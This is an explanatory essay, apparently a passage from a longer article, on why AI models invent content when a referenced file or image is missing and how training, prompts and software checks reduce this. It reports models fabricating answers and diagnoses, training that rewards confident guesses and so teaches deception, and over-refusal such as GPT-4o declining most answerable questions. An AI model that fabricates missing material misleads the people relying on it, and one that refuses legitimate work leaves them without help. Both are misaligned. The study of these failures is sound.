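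The model may not know when nobody is there to answer a clarifying question. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI notes that a model working through the API cannot know whether there is an end user apart from the developer. OpenAI's first Spec, in May 2024, described a planned setting called "interactive", which developers could turn off to get replies without clarifying questions. By October 2025, that setting was no longer on OpenAI's list, which included only a limit on how much the model could write. The model therefore has to rely on clues, such as a strict output format.

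A strict output format is a good reason not to ask a question, but it doesn't excuse inventing a number. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 Spec, lists asking clarifying questions as a guideline, which context alone can override, and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule, which takes an explicit instruction to override. "Only output an integer" makes a question unwelcome, but it isn't an instruction to lie. GPT-5.2 still usually attempted an answer under such format rules when the charts it needed were missing.

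Developers can solve much of the problem with a value that means "nothing here", such as null in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. In the employer's case, null works best with a second field that gives the reason.

| What happened | Years of experience | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The letter mentions six years | 6 | Found |
| The letter doesn't mention experience | null | Not stated |
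| No letter arrived | null | Letter missing |

A zero in the last row would be a claim about the applicant and might get them rejected. Without the status field, the employer couldn't tell an applicant who left out their experience from one whose good letter got lost.

The developer decides what the software will accept, so it is the developer's responsibility to allow a null. If the software accepts only whole numbers, a model has to break the format to answer honestly, and some interfaces prevent this by forcing the output to fit. The software also has to handle the null sensibly, since allowing nulls doesn't help if the software turns them all into zeros before saving the record.

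When a form allows an empty field, a model that makes up an entry is at fault. GPT-5.4 did this in Vohra's experiment, where it could have left the diagnosis empty. OpenAI already divides responsibility for confirmations in a similar way when a model operates a computer. Since GPT-5.4, developers using the API can decide when the model should ask for confirmation, but OpenAI has its own policy for high-risk actions.

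Decision models have even less room to flag missing material. *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) describes products that return fixed JSON with confidence probabilities instead of a written answer. Suppose the employer used one to sort applicants into "interview" and "reject", and it gave an applicant with no letter a 55% probability of "reject". The employer couldn't tell this result from a close decision about an applicant whose letter was there, so the developer would have to add a "no letter" option.

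Nulls also take up people's time. If letters are missing from 1% of the 10,000 applications and an employee spends two minutes on each null, that comes to 200 minutes. Invented figures, at 30 minutes each, could take up to 3,000 minutes, and some of the burden would fall on the applicants. If the upload system failed completely, the employee would find 10,000 nulls in the morning and know within minutes that something had broken. If the model had invented plausible numbers instead, the failure could go unnoticed for weeks.

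## Which changes to training, prompts and interfaces reduce invention?

A model that can ask a question or leave a field empty won't necessarily do either. OpenAI has tried to train models to report when something is missing. Developers who can't train a model can still change its instructions or the software around it.

### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI trains its reasoning models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI explains that this can teach a model to deceive, because graders make mistakes and a confident answer may earn an undeserved reward. To counter this, the company trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI removed important content from some requests, such as the image a question was about. In other tasks, it disabled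 the browsing tool or made the tool return error codes. It also set coding jobs that needed network access the model didn't have.

To train a model to ask for a missing report, a developer might take a request that came with a report, delete the report and have the model write several replies. A reply that points out the missing report earns a point, and an invented summary earns nothing. Over many such requests, the model becomes more likely to ask for the report. Grading is easy because the developer deleted the report, so any summary must be made up.

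GPT-5 Thinking's deception rates were 64% to 90% lower than o3's on the three tests that resembled this training: missing charts, broken browsing and coding tasks with obstacles. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the rate of failing to decline was only 16% lower, at 47% for GPT-5 Thinking compared with 56% for o3.

This pattern suggests that the training caused much of the improvement, since o3 also had plenty of room to improve on AbstentionBench. But the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to browse better, make fewer factual errors and flatter users less, and any of these changes might have helped. A fairer test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the impossible tasks and one without them.

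The improvement on missing charts didn't last. Even under lenient output rules, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 20 points more often than GPT-5.1, although OpenAI described its safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for the two earlier models. With a broken browsing tool, the rate stayed at about 9%. Behavior learned in training can apparently weaken in one setting while persisting in another.

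On impossible coding tasks, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. Some of these tasks didn't match the codebase the model was working in, and GPT-5.2 tended to respond by trying to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model made an honest attempt and didn't falsely claim success. But a developer who mentions code that isn't there has made a missing-reference request. They may have opened the wrong folder, and would probably rather be told that the code is missing than receive a new codebase.

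The GPT-5.2 results suggest that some training requests with missing content should have strict output rules, and that the model should be rewarded for breaking the format when it can't follow it honestly. Developers should also repeat the missing-chart test for every new model. OpenAI didn't list that test among its deception tests for GPT-6 Astra, so it's unclear whether the gain returned.

### The cost of declining too often

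A model could score perfectly on impossible tasks by declining everything, so training also needs requests where the material referred to exists and the model is rewarded for doing the work. OpenAI's deception rates can't show whether GPT-5 Thinking became too cautious. The model's AbstentionBench score can't show this either, because it covers only questions a model should decline.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how often models answer questions they should decline and how often they decline questions they should answer. They took questions that models could answer from a supplied passage and edited the question or passage, for example by removing a fact the answer needed. Some edits were mild enough that a competent model should still answer. On the single-passage version, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined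 more than 60% of those it should have answered.

If GPT-4o made both errors at the same rates in ordinary use, and one request in 1,000 lacked its file, it would wrongly decline more than 600 requests for every missing file it caught. The ratio would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary requests are easier than these edited ones and the researchers' prompt invited models to decline by offering a code for each reason. Still, a test that reported only the 4.3% would make GPT-4o look excellent by leaving out the requests it wrongly declined.

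Muhamed and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning didn't do better, but they concluded that training can improve a model's ability to decline the right questions. They compared more than 30 models, including versions of the open model OLMo-2 with different amounts of training. The result is encouraging, but comparing finished models gives weaker evidence than adding one kind of training to a model and measuring how often it wrongly answers and wrongly declines, before and after.

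### An instruction to stay within the material

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a change that takes much less work. In each of 30 cases, a model received a short text and a three-part question. Depending on the version, the text covered one, two or all three parts. In one case, the user asked whether they had to pay Britain's health surcharge, whether healthcare would then be free, and whether their family was covered. One version covered the payment and the family but not whether healthcare would be free, which made it tempting to assume that it was.

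The basic prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and gave it the text. Mohammadi then added two sentences telling the model to answer only from the reference material and to point out any part of the question that the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question five times with each prompt.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | With the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | With the instruction |
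|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about a part the text didn't cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Failed to answer a covered part | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction nearly eliminated claims about uncovered parts, but Llama also began to withhold some answers that were in the text.

Claude Haiku 4.5 graded these replies, including its own. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same replies and also found that claims about uncovered parts fell with the instruction, from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. But even with the instruction, it found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. Many of these additions overstated the text. For example, the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered a question about using one with a flat "No".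 Such cases are hard to judge, and Mohammadi, who labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the grades, agreed with Sonnet on 22 of them.

Haiku's 0% is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 30 cases had a gap. If the model always gave the same kind of answer to a given case, 25 cases without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

Mohammadi's instruction may not work as well when a file is missing entirely, since the model always had some reference material in Mohammadi's cases. If a developer used the same instruction and no material arrived, "the reference material above" would refer to something that doesn't exist. The Stanford researchers' instruction to rely on the visual evidence had the same flaw, and it made models more likely to describe missing images. It also lacked guidance on what to do without evidence, which Mohammadi's included. Testing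 the two halves of Mohammadi's instruction separately, with some cases that contain no material, would show which half matters.

A developer can avoid a false presupposition by writing the instruction as a condition, such as "If the user mentions a file that isn't in this conversation, say that you can't see it." This wording is accurate whether or not a file arrived.

Telling a model to abstain will not help much if it mistakes the wrong material for the right material. Mohammadi cites a study of small models by Yohanes Setiawan, who found that this instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A later draft is misleading in the same way if truncation has removed the first draft and the model mistakes the later one for it.

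Instructions added to OpenAI's coding agent Codex also substantially reduce how often the new models fail to mention obstacles such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models' system card, whose highlights Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses the term "known obstacles". If the model has already detected the obstacle, the instruction only has to make it report the problem, so a model that never detected the missing file would need a different remedy.

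### Telling the model what arrived

Upload software can usually detect whether a file arrived, and it can pass this information to the model as a line of text. Including more detail in that line can make the reply more useful.

| What the software tells the model | What the model can accurately tell the user |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "I can't see a report in this chat." |
| "Files received: none" | "No file has reached this chat." |
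| "report.pdf: upload failed, 60 MB, limit 50 MB" | "Your report is over the 50 MB limit. Could you send a smaller version, or paste in the part you need?" |
| "report.pdf: received, no readable text" | "Your report arrived, but I can't read any text in it. Is it a scan?" |

Without the third line, a user might upload the same oversized file again and get the same result. There is some evidence that models can learn to use such messages. OpenAI's impossible tasks included tools that returned error codes, and GPT-5 Thinking's deception rate with a broken browsing tool was 11%, compared with 61% for o3.

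The software should write the "Files received" line only after it has extracted the file's text, because Asadi and colleagues found that falsely reporting one attachment greatly increased invention. They didn't test a true count of zero, so "Files received: none" may not reduce invention by a similar amount. In AbsenceBench, markers helped models find deleted lines, which suggests that the line could help.

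A notice that no files arrived could also mislead a model, because people sometimes paste a report into the message and still call it "attached". A model that relied only on the notice would then reply that the report was missing, so the developer should instruct it to check the message as well.

### A warning before the message goes out

When a user mentions an attachment but presses Send without adding one, a chat product could warn them before the request reaches the model. Email programs such as Gmail and Outlook have offered this warning for years, and Thunderbird lets users edit the list of words that trigger it.

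A reminder triggered by words such as "attached" will miss some requests that need a file and flag others that don't. It would miss "Summarize the report" and wrongly flag "Write an email saying the invoice is attached." Chats also cause a false alarm that is less common in email, because someone who uploads a report in their first message may still call it "the attached report" in their fifth. The software should therefore check the whole conversation for a file before it warns them.

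If dismissing a reminder takes three seconds, and a correct reminder saves the minute it would take to answer the model's question, one correct reminder makes up for 20 false ones. In practice, the acceptable number of false reminders is probably lower, because people who see many of them learn to dismiss reminders without reading them.

For long jobs, the software can let the model ask the user a question without pausing its work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. OpenAI doesn't say how often the model correctly judges which decisions are consequential.

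### The same request with and without its file

Developers can check whether any of these changes works by running the same request with and without its file and comparing the answers. Asadi and colleagues suggest that if a model's answers to a type of question hardly change when the images are removed, the model isn't basing those answers on the images.

The comparison should be made question by question, because totals can mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 X-rays are normal and a model reads all 100 correctly. Without the images, it might still call 60 of them normal, chosen at random. The totals would match, but the two readings would differ on about 48 of the 100 X-rays.

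Some answers, such as a short email to accompany a report, needn't change when the report is missing. For a summary, the tester can also swap in a different report, perhaps one in which revenue fell instead of rising. A model that reads the file will change its summary to match.

A tester can run each request with and without the file, and give credit only if the model does the task when the file is there and says the file is missing when it isn't. This catches needless denials as well as inventions. A model that answers everything scores zero, as does one that declines everything. A model that succeeds on 90 of 100 requests with the file and reports it missing on 90 without it scores between 80 and 90, depending on how many requests it fails both times.

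Software can make similar comparisons while a product is in use. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of AI models that interpret heart images. A controlling program compared each model's original answers with its answers to reworded questions and to questions without the image. The individual models still sometimes described missing images, but the whole system's rate of doing so fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. This method requires running the models several times for each request, so if the only concern is a failed upload, checking whether the file arrived takes much less computation.

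### Removing questions that don't need the picture

Runs without images can also help repair benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues' filter, B-Clean, discards every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. In an optional extra step, testers train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the discarded ones, then remove whatever else that model gets right. The researchers skipped this step when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks. Model rankings changed on two of them. On MMMU-Pro, the test of 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76.0% to 68.0%. On the 428 of 1,730 questions that remained, it trailed by 67.1% to 68.2%, a difference of about five questions. That difference is too small to show that Gemini is better at reading images, but GPT-5.1's original lead had clearly depended on questions that didn't need them.

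B-Clean doesn't itself make a model invent less, but it might help indirectly, because developers who optimize for the cleaned benchmark have less reason to reward answers that ignore the image. It classifies replies given without the image only as right or wrong, so it treats an invented wrong answer the same as a request for the image. Testers could use the same runs to measure invention if they also counted the replies that mention the missing image. They would first have to drop the instruction, used in some of these benchmarks, to select exactly one answer.

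### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Why the material is missing | Warning before sending | File list and upload errors | Training or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forgot to attach it | Catches it if the wording gives it away | Confirms that no file arrived | The model can ask for it |
| The upload failed | Can hold the message until the upload succeeds | Gives the reason | The model can ask, but can't explain the failure |
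| A template slot is empty | Works only if the program checks for leftover placeholders | No help | The model can point out the placeholder |
| The software dropped or summarized it | No help | Helps only if the list also covers removed messages | The model can say it can't find the text, but may use a later draft by mistake |
| It is in another chat | No help | No help | The model can search, if it has a tool |
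| It never existed | Can't tell it from a forgotten file | Confirms only that no file arrived | The model can say that it can't find it |

Training and instructions can help with every case in the table, but the results can be unreliable, as GPT-5.2 shows. The software checks cover fewer cases but don't depend on the model to detect the problem. A developer whose main concern is failed uploads should start with the upload system. If users often write "as we discussed", the developer has to rely on the model's behaviour and its search tool.

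A program that fills in a template can search the finished request for leftover braces before sending it. The check takes almost no effort or computing time, and it catches the error before a model can invent the missing text, such as a customer's letter. It should stop only requests that the program filled in itself, since some placeholders are intentional.
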